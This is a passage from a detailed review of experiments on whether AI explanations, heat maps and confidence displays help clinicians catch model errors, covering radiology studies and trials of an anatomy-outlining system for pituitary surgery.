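| Exposes 18 errors and casts doubt on 20 correct answers | 60 | 32.3 | 92.3 |
| Exposes 4 errors, no false alarms | 80 | 3.4 | 83.4 |
| Casts doubt on half of all answers at random | 40 | 42.5 | 82.5 |

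The second row matters in practice because cases the model gets wrong may also be hard for people. If there are no false alarms and the person gets the usual 85% of flagged cases right, the explanation has to expose at least 6 of the model's 20 errors for the pair to do better than the person alone. The last row resembles a heat map that looks equally sensible for right and wrong answers, as some of the chest X-ray maps did. The pair's accuracy then falls between the model's and the person's.

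A model that is usually wrong can still improve a person's accuracy if its explanations let the person recognize its correct answers. In an example from Fok and Weld, an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always show whether its answer is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help.

### The 29 results

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with a model's advice and explanations. In 21 of them, the person and model together did not outperform both the person alone and the model alone. In three they did, but they also did so when the person saw only the model's answer and confidence, without an explanation. The remaining five showed a clear gain, and Fok and Weld classified only those five as having explanations that let people check the model's answer. One of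 the five involved mazes, and the other four involved trivia or other written questions.

The pattern is striking, but it may partly reflect how the explanations were classified. Fok and Weld classified them after the results were known, and in a borderline case they could easily have concluded that an explanation allowed checking because it had worked. They describe checkability as a matter of degree, yet their table uses only yes and no. They count written reasons as checkable for some multiple-choice questions but not for logic puzzles or questions about long documents. These decisions may be right, but someone who doesn't know the results should make them.

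The logic puzzles come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which Fok and Weld co-wrote. In experiments with more than 1,500 people, explanations improved decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so they added little beyond showing the model's confidence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the logic task and found that the gain from combining people and the model was real, but only a small part of what an ideal user could have achieved with the same information.

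In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose among a maze's four exits with advice from a simulated model that was right 80% of the time. People working alone had scored 83.5% in pilot studies. Whenever the model was wrong, the researchers drew its path through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the error.

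In the first experiment, with 340 participants, these paths reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 cells). In mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it. Further experiments found less over-reliance when the explanation was easier to follow or the reward for a correct answer was higher. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation has to make checking much easier than solving the problem.

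This supports Fok and Weld's proposed mechanism better than it supports their table. The main measure was over-reliance. Accuracy in the large mazes did rise, but that result was exploratory. It also came from a comparison with people who had the model's answer but no path, whereas complementary performance requires the person and model together to beat both the model alone and people working alone.

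### Whether anyone can check a diagnosis

Only one of the 29 results, from a study of sepsis treatment, comes from medicine, and none involves medical scans or driving. Three involve sorting images, and Fok and Weld classify none of the explanations in those three as checkable. They expect that most explanations in medicine can't be checked either, because showing which features influenced a diagnosis doesn't establish that the diagnosis is correct.

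The retinal map is a partial exception, because a doctor who sees it mark fluid where the scan shows none has found an error. But the second network may still produce a wrong referral from a correct map. By contrast, a valid path through a maze confirms the answer, but an invalid path doesn't show whether the answer is right.

Even a perfect map could not have let a doctor confirm every referral on the day of the scan. De Fauw and colleagues judged the recommendations against patients' later records, which no doctor had at the first visit. Even with photographs of the retina and clinical notes, their eight experts all agreed on only 63.5% of cases. When a model marks a nodule on a scan, the doctor has one place to look, but checking an answer of "no nodule" means searching the whole scan.

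Explanations can also expose bad reasoning. Fok and Weld mention a lung-cancer model that justifies its diagnosis by highlighting something outside the lung. They give two reasons why this seldom helps. Models often make mistakes for plausible reasons, so the explanation doesn't reveal the mistake. And when the reason is bad, the answer may still be right, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch and saves no time.

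Fidelity matters much more in the lung example than in the maze. A path through a maze is a good check no matter how the model found it, but a highlight outside the lung is a reason to doubt the diagnosis only if the model relied on that area. If it didn't, the doctor may reject a sound diagnosis because of a faulty heat map.

### Replies and later evidence

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can be useful without letting anyone verify the answer. They begin with an ideal user who extracts everything relevant from a scan and the model's output. A program computes the explanation from the same scan and output, so it gives this user no new information. Explanations can therefore help only people who miss something, for example by directing their attention to it.

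They measure how much there is to gain on a task by comparing two scores:

Δ = R_X − R_∅

R_X is the average score of an ideal user who has all the case information, and R_∅ is the best average score possible without looking at individual cases. In their medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Using patient records and chest X-rays, they estimate Δ at about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of R_∅. The explanations they tried, including LIME, SHAP and similar cases, provided much less of this value on their own, so a doctor would still have to get most of it from the X-ray and the records. The doctors' decisions in this example came from rules applied to radiology reports, so it doesn't show how real doctors would respond.

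Guo and colleagues point out that a general warning can be more useful than an explanation of a specific case. A doctor can't verify a particular answer from a note that the model is unreliable, but the note may lead them to look more closely at the scan.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7, even though random highlights can't help anyone verify that a review is fake. However, people were poor at this task without explanations, and the highlights may simply have made them readier to follow the model. Fok and Weld's table also lists the experiment as one without complementary performance, meaning that the person and model together didn't outperform both the person alone and the model alone.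 Guo and colleagues have a good case that explanations can be useful without being checkable, if useful means improving decisions at all, but this experiment doesn't refute the narrower claim that complementary performance requires checkable explanations.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen students judged a language model's answers to competition-level maths problems. Their judgements were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference is about four of the 152 judgements in each condition, so it is better evidence of no benefit than of harm.

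For larger tests, the researchers used other language models as judges. They divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without seeing the justification. The score was the judges' accuracy with the justification, averaged over the four groups, so a judge that approves everything scores only 0.5, even if the model is usually right. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because their wrong answers came with convincing justifications. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but adding new information did, either from comparing several attempts at the same maths problem or from checking facts against an outside source. These were text tasks, but the Doppler probe in the operating theatre provides outside information of the same kind.

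Broader reviews show that complementary performance is rare. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experiments and found that pairs did worse on average than the better of the person and the model, by 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the model, as in the invented example above, and to lose when the model was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 across 171 results, although pairs beat people working alone. The results varied widely, and the averages cover all kinds of help from models, so they don't show whether checkable explanations are an exception.

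Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also want to put verification ahead of explanations added afterwards, but by verification they mean that experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify the system. A hospital could learn from this how often the system is wrong, but a doctor would still need a way to find out whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

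### One decision or many

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations can help engineers find faults and auditors examine a system, and may help users learn over time what a model can do. A surgeon who works with the same system for years might learn from faithful explanations that its outlines are less accurate when there is bleeding or smoke, and check them more carefully in those conditions. Unfaithful explanations could lead the surgeon to take extra care in the wrong conditions.

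Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting a wrong answer from the model. Fok and Weld object that this definition judges people by an outcome they couldn't have known. They would instead ask whether the user had reason to expect the model to do better than the user would have done alone. If a person is right 60% of the time and the model 99.999%, following the model is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong.

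## Experiments with doctors and other readers of images

An explanation could help someone reading an image notice when the model's answer is wrong, or teach them over many images what the model tends to rely on. Two large experiments with lay people tested these uses separately, and heat maps were much better for teaching than for catching errors.

### Lay people judging birds, wolves and foxes

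In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues tested two kinds of heat map and two kinds of prototype network with 950 people recruited online. The main task used photographs of birds, because few people know bird species well enough to do without the explanations. In one version, participants saw a single answer from the model with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. With Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With a prototype network of the kind Rudin recommends, they accepted 73.2% of the right answers and 53.6% of the wrong ones.

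In another version, participants saw four candidate species for each photograph, with the names hidden and a separate explanation for each, and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Grad-CAM maps helped participants somewhat in identifying the network's answer, but hardly helped them judge whether it was correct. Participants picked the correct species 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. On the photographs the network got wrong, they could identify the species it had chosen 53.6% of the time.

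Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they said a model without them would need to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, instead tested whether people who have studied a network's heat maps can predict its answers on new images. The 1,150 participants saw 15 training images in three rounds, each with the network's answer and, for most groups, a heat map. After each round, they predicted which of two possible answers the network would give for each of seven new images, without seeing heat maps.

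One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Averaged over the three rounds, people who had seen no heat maps correctly predicted its answers 61.6% of the time, and people who had seen Grad-CAM maps did so 82.5% of the time. For a network that sorted leaves into two plant families, the figures were 75.2% without heat maps and 85.0% with SmoothGrad. For a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, no heat-map method helped people predict its answers.

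Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox maps failed because they show which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts. Anyone can check a new photograph for snow, but knowing that the network uses the ears doesn't help much if both kinds of fox have ears and the network tells them apart by shape. Heat maps also helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation.

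The heat-map methods that scored best on a deletion test of fidelity were not the most useful to people, and higher scores were weakly associated with lower usefulness. Fidelity may still help people, since deletion scores are an unreliable measure of it.

### A model that mistakes old age for pneumonia

If heat maps can reveal that a network relies on snow, they might also warn a doctor that a medical model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive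 pulmonary disease was a cause.

Each clinician first saw two patients without a model's help, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

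| Predictions shown | Change from baseline, no heat map | Change from baseline, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet showing them recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they are unlikely to have undone most of the damage.

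To benefit from such a map, a clinician would have had to notice that the colour lay on bone, guess that the model was responding to bone density, connect low density with age, and realise that the model was treating age as if it were a sign of pneumonia on the X-ray. Even then, the patient might still have pneumonia, because a model can reach a correct answer for a bad reason, as Fok and Weld point out.

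### Heat maps, text or both

A written explanation can spare the reader some of that guesswork. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heat maps with text in an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. For each X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". One set came with no explanation, one with Grad-CAM heat maps, one with short written explanations, and one with both.

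The same network made all the suggestions, although participants believed they were working with four different models. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. The text came from a language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so it read like a radiologist's writing.

Three radiologists rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings measure neither fidelity nor plausibility. A sentence about a hazy patch in the left lung counts as correct if the patch is there, whether or not the network used it. An explanation can therefore be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong, and vice versa. Kayser and colleagues give an example of each combination.

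| Model's suggestion | Explanations | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, correct | Rated highly | High accuracy, especially with text |
| Aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), correct | Rated poorly | Lower accuracy than with no explanation |
| Atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), wrong | Rated poorly | Helped participants notice the error |
| Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), wrong | Rated highly | Led participants to agree with the error |

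Accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the averages combined effects in opposite directions. When the model was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only text than with only heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When a wrong suggestion came with only text and that text was relatively accurate, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than without an explanation.

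Text did lead to higher accuracy than heat maps, by 6.6 points, when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, because participants tended to accept the suggestion anyway. Overall, they agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when it gave text explanations and 63.8% of the time on average in the other conditions. Text seems to have made people more willing to accept the model's suggestions, which lowers accuracy when those suggestions are wrong.

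Heat maps and text together worked best when the explanations were accurate for right suggestions and inaccurate for wrong ones. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Across all cases, the gain disappeared. The result is encouraging for developers, who could try to make such matches more common, but it helps doctors less because they can't know in advance which cases match.

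The participants' opinions were unreliable. On average, they ranked text explanations first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### Marking a region or showing a similar case

Another online experiment, in 2022, compared explanations that point to part of the image with explanations that show a similar case. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays. For each one, they looked at the X-ray first, then received advice from a supposed AI system, which they could accept, change or reject. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

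The form of explanation was one of two things the experiment varied. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's, with a note that the system had found the two similar. Three radiologists made all the explanations by hand to imitate a good system, so the experiment did not test how well existing software would produce them.

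| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical case alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was statistically significant for right advice but not for wrong advice, perhaps because each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice. With this mix of cases, the overall figure was higher with boxes, at about 75.5% against 70.5%. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with boxes.

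The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure they called "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Physicians who were shown boxes accepted the advice more readily and after less thought, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians' opinions of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so they were apparently unaware of the effect. RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the results, quotes Paul Yi, one of the researchers, warning colleagues against relying too much on the computer's advice.

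Every group received advice with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none, or how many of the errors the physicians would have made without advice.

### How an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

A convincing explanation is evidence that the answer is right only if wrong answers get convincing explanations less often. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, a share a of its right answers come with convincing explanations, and so does a share b of its wrong ones. For someone who has just seen a convincing explanation, the chance that the answer is right is

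0.7a / (0.7a + 0.3b)

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the chance that the answer is right rises from 70% to about 90%, and the user has learned a lot from the explanation. If a and b are equal, the chance stays at 70%. In the bird experiment, people who saw Grad-CAM maps were convinced by 72.4% of right answers and 67.2% of wrong ones, which would raise the chance only from 70% to 71.5%.

A user sees one explanation at a time and has no direct way to find out b. The user can easily see that the marked region looks abnormal, or that the text describes something that is in the lung, and take that as confirmation. But in many wrong diagnoses, the shadow is there and has a different cause from the one diagnosed.

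In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, wrong suggestions tended to come with less accurate explanations, so participants could have treated an inaccurate explanation as a warning sign. But three experienced radiologists rated the accuracy, and a junior doctor who could reliably tell that the text misdescribed an X-ray might not have needed the model's help to read it.

Other experiments point the same way. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) review 51 studies of medical professionals using explanations of image models. They also discuss some studies they excluded because people had designed the explanations by hand. In one of these, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. In another, eye-tracking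 showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points even without an explanation. Most of the harm in that trial came from the wrong predictions, and the main problem with the heat maps was that they didn't undo it.

### Trials in which explanations helped

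Some trials have had better results. Ud Din and colleagues single out two small ones by Federico Cabitza's group. In the first (2024), 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map laid over the image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the second (2025), 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than with the usual display of a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability.

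These displays gave clinicians something to compare, whereas a heat map or a fluent sentence usually supports one answer. That may explain why showing similar cases worked well here but less well than showing boxes in the experiment with 220 physicians, where the typical X-ray illustrated only the condition the system had suggested. The difference may also be partly luck, because so few participants tested these displays.

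The user's expertise may also matter. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which visual explanations helped physicians who did not specialize in reading X-rays, and another from the same year in which maps of suspected lung nodules did not improve performance.

The review's evidence on skin cancer is mostly about opinions. One melanoma study found that trust varied considerably between explanation methods, and another measured how much dermatologists agreed with five kinds of heat map. A third built a detector from visual cues that people can interpret. The review classifies none of the three as explicitly measuring whether explanations changed anyone's diagnosis.

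In a 2024 experiment, Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the extra gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Comparing the surgeons' results with the heat map only to their results alone would therefore have overstated its benefit. Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the explanation, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

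Ud Din and colleagues make this point themselves when they discuss the experiment. But they still count the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the 23 positive results, out of 34, in their tally of effects on decisions. The tally probably makes explanations look more helpful than they were, because some of the improvement came from the model's answers.

The findings on safety are less encouraging. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's errors. The two by Cabitza's group found protection, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. In the other, a 2025 experiment on breast cancer by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations. Their accuracy was highest with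 the simplest display and fell as the researchers added detail.

The review concludes that explanations using similar cases and familiar medical concepts are more promising than heat maps. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Of the 51 studies, 33 included ten or fewer clinicians, and the review rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Its strongest evidence for example-based explanations is an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. It also leaves out the trials by Kayser and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues, which are among the largest on the subject.

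A second review from 2026, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers medical AI more broadly and is less favourable. It found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) looked at a harder task, working out how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, readers said explanations of individual lesions helped them catch local errors, because they could compare each marked lesion with the scan. These explanations did not show how the system got from the lesions to a stage, so errors in that step were harder to find. Readers most trusted an explanation that followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort.

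### Uncertainty in brain tumour outlines

A system can show where its output is doubtful instead of giving reasons for it. In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) built a system that outlines meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours, on MRI scans. It reports the tumour's volume with a 95% interval and colours the places where the outline is uncertain. They tested the software against expert outlines, but no doctors used the results to make decisions.

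The system consists of five networks. For every voxel (a pixel of a three-dimensional scan), each network estimates the probability of tumour and also how unsure it is of that estimate. The system then adds up two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average variance within the networks + variance between their estimates

If four networks give a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives 0.4, the variance between them is 0.04. If the average variance within the networks is 0.01, the total is 0.05, mostly because the networks disagree. Disagreement is often high where a tumour touches a normal structure that also looks bright on the scan. Uncertainty within the networks is high along blurred edges.

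The system calculates an interval for the tumour's volume by drawing 1,000 possible probabilities for each voxel. An inner outline contains the voxels that are very likely to be tumour, and an outer one also includes those that might be. The volumes inside these two outlines are the ends of the interval. A doctor could use the interval to judge whether a tumour has really grown. If one scan gives 10 cm³ with an interval from 9 to 11, a later reading of 10.5 could be measurement error.

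On 68 scans from the researchers' own hospital, the 95% interval contained the expert's volume 93% of the time, which is close to ideal. On scans of 353 patients from another hospital, the rate fell to 72.8%. Part of the drop may have come from a difference in preparation, since software had removed the skull from the second hospital's images. The outlines were equally good at both hospitals, with a median Dice score of 0.93, so a hospital that checked only Dice scores would have missed that the system had become overconfident.

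Doctors' responses to these intervals are still unknown, and Guennoun and colleagues leave that question to future studies. The experiment with 220 physicians gives some reason for caution about displaying confidence at all, because the same figure can evidently affect experts and non-experts in opposite ways. Its system showed a random confidence figure between 65% and 94%, with more precise explanations when the figure was higher. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists more than typical cases did only if the stated confidence was high, but helped radiologists more only if it was low.

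### From still images to live work

Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, from 2020, a hospital gave 45 emergency physicians an AI system's predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, from 2025, a system that explained its grading of narrowed neck arteries during ultrasound examinations significantly improved diagnosis at three centres. These results hardly contradict each other because the tasks were so different, but they show that a result from one setting may not carry over to another.

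Participants in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without explanations and 43.1 seconds with heat maps and text. Someone reading a still image at a desk has time for the extra seven seconds. In the pituitary operation, the endoscope would have produced about 170 new frames in that time, and the outline might have moved.

Surgeons can also move the camera, wash away blood or use another instrument, which these experiments left out. Any of these might reveal an error that is not visible in a single frame. Errors could therefore be either harder or easier to catch during live surgery than in the experiments.

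Another difference is how often the model is wrong. It was wrong in 30% of the cases in one experiment and 25% in another, and in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues a biased model provided the assistance in half of the assisted cases. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them. A doctor whose system is wrong once in several hundred cases may be far less watchful when an error occurs. None of the studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues followed clinicians over time to find out.

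## Anatomy outlines in surgery: a survey, two trials and the first operations

In 2026 the University College London team that built the pituitary outline published four kinds of study on it: a survey of surgeons' opinions, a randomised online trial, a crossover trial on a surgical simulator, and the first operations on patients. The operations are the most realistic, but they are the least useful for learning what surgeons do when the outline is wrong. Researchers can deliberately show bad outlines to someone at a computer, but they can hardly do that during an operation.

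### Surgeons' opinions of the displays

In the survey, Khan and colleagues asked 47 neurosurgeons, about two thirds of them consultants, to rate the five displays described earlier from 1 to 5 on five questions. The table shows the ratings for two of those questions and the average across all five questions.

| Display | Shows how accurate the prediction is | Helps me understand how the AI works | Average of five ratings |
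|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | 4.32 | 4.00 | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | 4.38 | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | 4.11 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Similar training images | 3.64 | 3.83 | 3.68 |
| Heat map | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.62 |

The surgeons gave the certainty map the highest mark for understanding and the heat map the lowest, even though a heat map is supposed to show something about how a network reaches its output and a certainty map isn't. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have felt satisfied with a display they had misunderstood. The surgeons also ranked the displays against a plain outline with no explanation, and neither the heat map nor the similar images ranked significantly higher than the outline.

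One surgeon objected that a heat map shows which part of the image the model is using but not whether the model is confident. Another complained that the colour lay on the most obvious landmarks and less on the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous. The researchers had coloured the heat map by hand, so the second complaint is a sensible request about the display but is not evidence about the network.

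In *Can surgeons trust AI?*, Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's predictions need not be perfectly accurate, as long as the surgeon understands why the model produced them. For surgical video, they suggest explaining the outputs with Integrated Gradients. The survey suggests that many surgeons would rather know how far to trust the outline than why the model drew it. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Brandenburg and colleagues also want systems to show uncertainty.

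Surgeons disagreed even about the favourite display, the certainty map. Some thought it would show them where to take more care near the carotid, while others found it cluttered and doubted its value during live surgery. On the whole they considered numbers more practical in the operating room and maps more useful for teaching afterwards. But they didn't know how to act on the numbers. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to accept 80% if the other structures scored in the 60s and to reject it if they scored in the 90s. Surgeons have to set their own thresholds for now, and Khan and colleagues list the development of meaningful ones as a research priority.

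### How the percentage can mislead

A threshold would be hard to set because the theatre system's score is an average over the whole outlined region. Suppose 900 pixels in the middle have a probability of 0.98 and 100 along the border have 0.55. The score is (882 + 55) / 1,000 = 0.937, which the monitor shows as 94%. Yet the probability is barely above one half at the border next to the carotid, which is the part a surgeon most needs to get right.

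If the model left out the doubtful strip, the score would rise to 98%, whether or not the strip was sella. If the outline instead spread dangerously over the artery and the model gave those 100 pixels a probability of 0.97, the score would be 97.9%, which the surgeon would also see as 98%.

Low scores are easy to misread too. If the software counts a pixel as sella whenever its probability is above 0.5, the average over those pixels can never fall below 50%. A surgeon might read 60% as "fairly sure" when it is near the bottom of the possible range.

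A certainty map would at least show that the doubt is concentrated at the border, but it would not expose a confident mistake, because it displays the same probabilities. Khan and colleagues explain that averaged probabilities measure how ambiguous a scene is to the model, not how similar it is to the training data. The model may therefore assign confident probabilities even when a patient's anatomy is unlike anything it was trained on.

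Systems that compare the outputs of several networks, like the one for meningiomas, can give some warning of unfamiliar scenes. To keep up with the theatre video, five networks would have to process a total of 120 images a second, instead of 24 for one network. Khan and colleagues say this extra computation currently limits the use of such methods during operations, but not in reviews afterwards.

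### Confidence labels in an online trial

In an earlier experiment in 2024, Khan and colleagues tested the outline without any certainty display. Twenty-four people, from medical students to expert surgeons, drew the sella on six still images. They then saw the model's outline on top of their own and could revise their drawing. The average Dice score rose from 70.7% to 77.5%. Students improved from 66.2% to 78.9%, but experts only from 73.4% to 74.5%.

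With the model's help, students therefore scored higher than experts, but probably not because they knew the anatomy better. Students changed 25 of their 36 drawings and experts 14 of theirs, so the students' scores depended more on how well the model scored. After revision, 22.2% of the students' drawings and 16.7% of the experts' were worse. Because everyone drew unaided first, some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

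The randomised trial, published as *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (2026), tested whether extra information would help people decide when to trust the model's outline. The researchers divided 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery into two equal groups. Both groups could see the outline, and one also received an explanation of the model, information about earlier publications, and labels showing how reliable each outline was. Participants marked the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the outline available, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each. The model's outlines got worse with each clip except the last.

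Sixty-four people finished. The table gives their median trust.

| Clip | Outline only | Outline, labels and background |
|---|---|---|
| Model at its best | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Model at its worst | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Clinicians in both groups trusted the worst outline less than the best, so many of them could apparently see that something was wrong even without the additional information. That information lowered trust in the worst outline by a further 0.67 points. Trust in the best outline was the same in both groups, so the information did not make clinicians suspicious of everything. For the final clip, lower trust is an improvement only if the outline warranted it. Otherwise, it could be a lingering effect of the bad clip before.

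The trial can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the background information. That would have required two more groups, one with only the labels and one with only the background. The labels seem the more likely cause because they changed with the clip, but someone who has read about a model's weaknesses may also be quicker to spot them.

Lower trust did not clearly lead to better drawings. Both groups improved with the outline, and their Dice scores did not differ significantly on either the best or the worst clip. When the model was inaccurate, scores in the group with extra information were less spread out, with an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) of 0.07 instead of 0.21. That might mean fewer people made large errors by following the bad outline, which would matter for safety even if the typical score stayed the same. Senior clinicians with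 the extra information had a higher median score on the best clip, 0.95 against 0.90, but this could be chance (p = 0.066).

### Operating on a simulator

Drawing around a structure on a screen is a small part of surgery. *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* (2026) reports a trial in which 15 trainees and four experts each removed simulated tumours with and without the system, in random order and at least two weeks apart. This crossover design compares surgeons with themselves, which matters because there were few participants and their skill varied widely.

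The main outcome, a standard rating of surgical technique in which higher is better, averaged 19.79 with the system and 17.32 without, a statistically significant difference. Reported workload was also significantly higher with the system, at 26.42 against 22.26. The second monitor gives the surgeon one more thing to look at and assess, and a simulator can't show how much that would hinder the surgeon when a patient starts to bleed. Every participant considered the system a useful training tool.

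The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to trainees, whose average rose from 16.60 to 19.20, and call the experts' performance stable. Their own averages don't quite support this, because the overall figures are only possible if the four experts' average rose from about 20 to about 22, nearly as much as the trainees'. Four people are too few to establish whether experts benefit.

The trial also tested the system as a whole. Surgeons were rated better on average when the outlines were available, but the results do not show whether they caught the outlines' mistakes. The researchers left the study of over-reliance to later work.

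STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) did test this in an experiment on robotic surgery. Nineteen surgeons judged incision suggestions that an AI system had overlaid on the image. They accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions and 60.6% of the wrong ones (43 of 71). Their overall accuracy was 65.4%, which implies that there were about 160 correct suggestions and that someone who accepted everything would have been right about 69% of the time. The surgeons' vetting slightly lowered accuracy because they rejected about 37 correct suggestions and only 28 wrong ones. However, rejecting a good incision may only waste time, while accepting a bad one can injure the patient.

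### The first operations

Khan and colleagues enrolled eight patients for the first operations, all under one senior surgeon and his team. The system ran in six operations. In the other two, both on the same day, the computer failed to restart properly because it kept trying to boot from a network. The team fixed the settings and the fault did not return.

The researchers changed the model between sessions, and they recorded how well its outlines matched the anatomy.

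| Patient | Model's targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sella | Part of the outline lay over a carotid artery |
| 4 | Sella and carotids | Sella accurate, but only the centre of the carotid bulge marked |
| 5 | Sella and carotids | Both satisfactory |
| 6 | Sella and carotids | Only partly correct, in a patient with two previous operations |
| 7 | Sella and carotids | Only the sella visible, and the outline accurate at its centre |
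| 8 | Sella and carotids | Sella accurate, carotids better than in the previous session |

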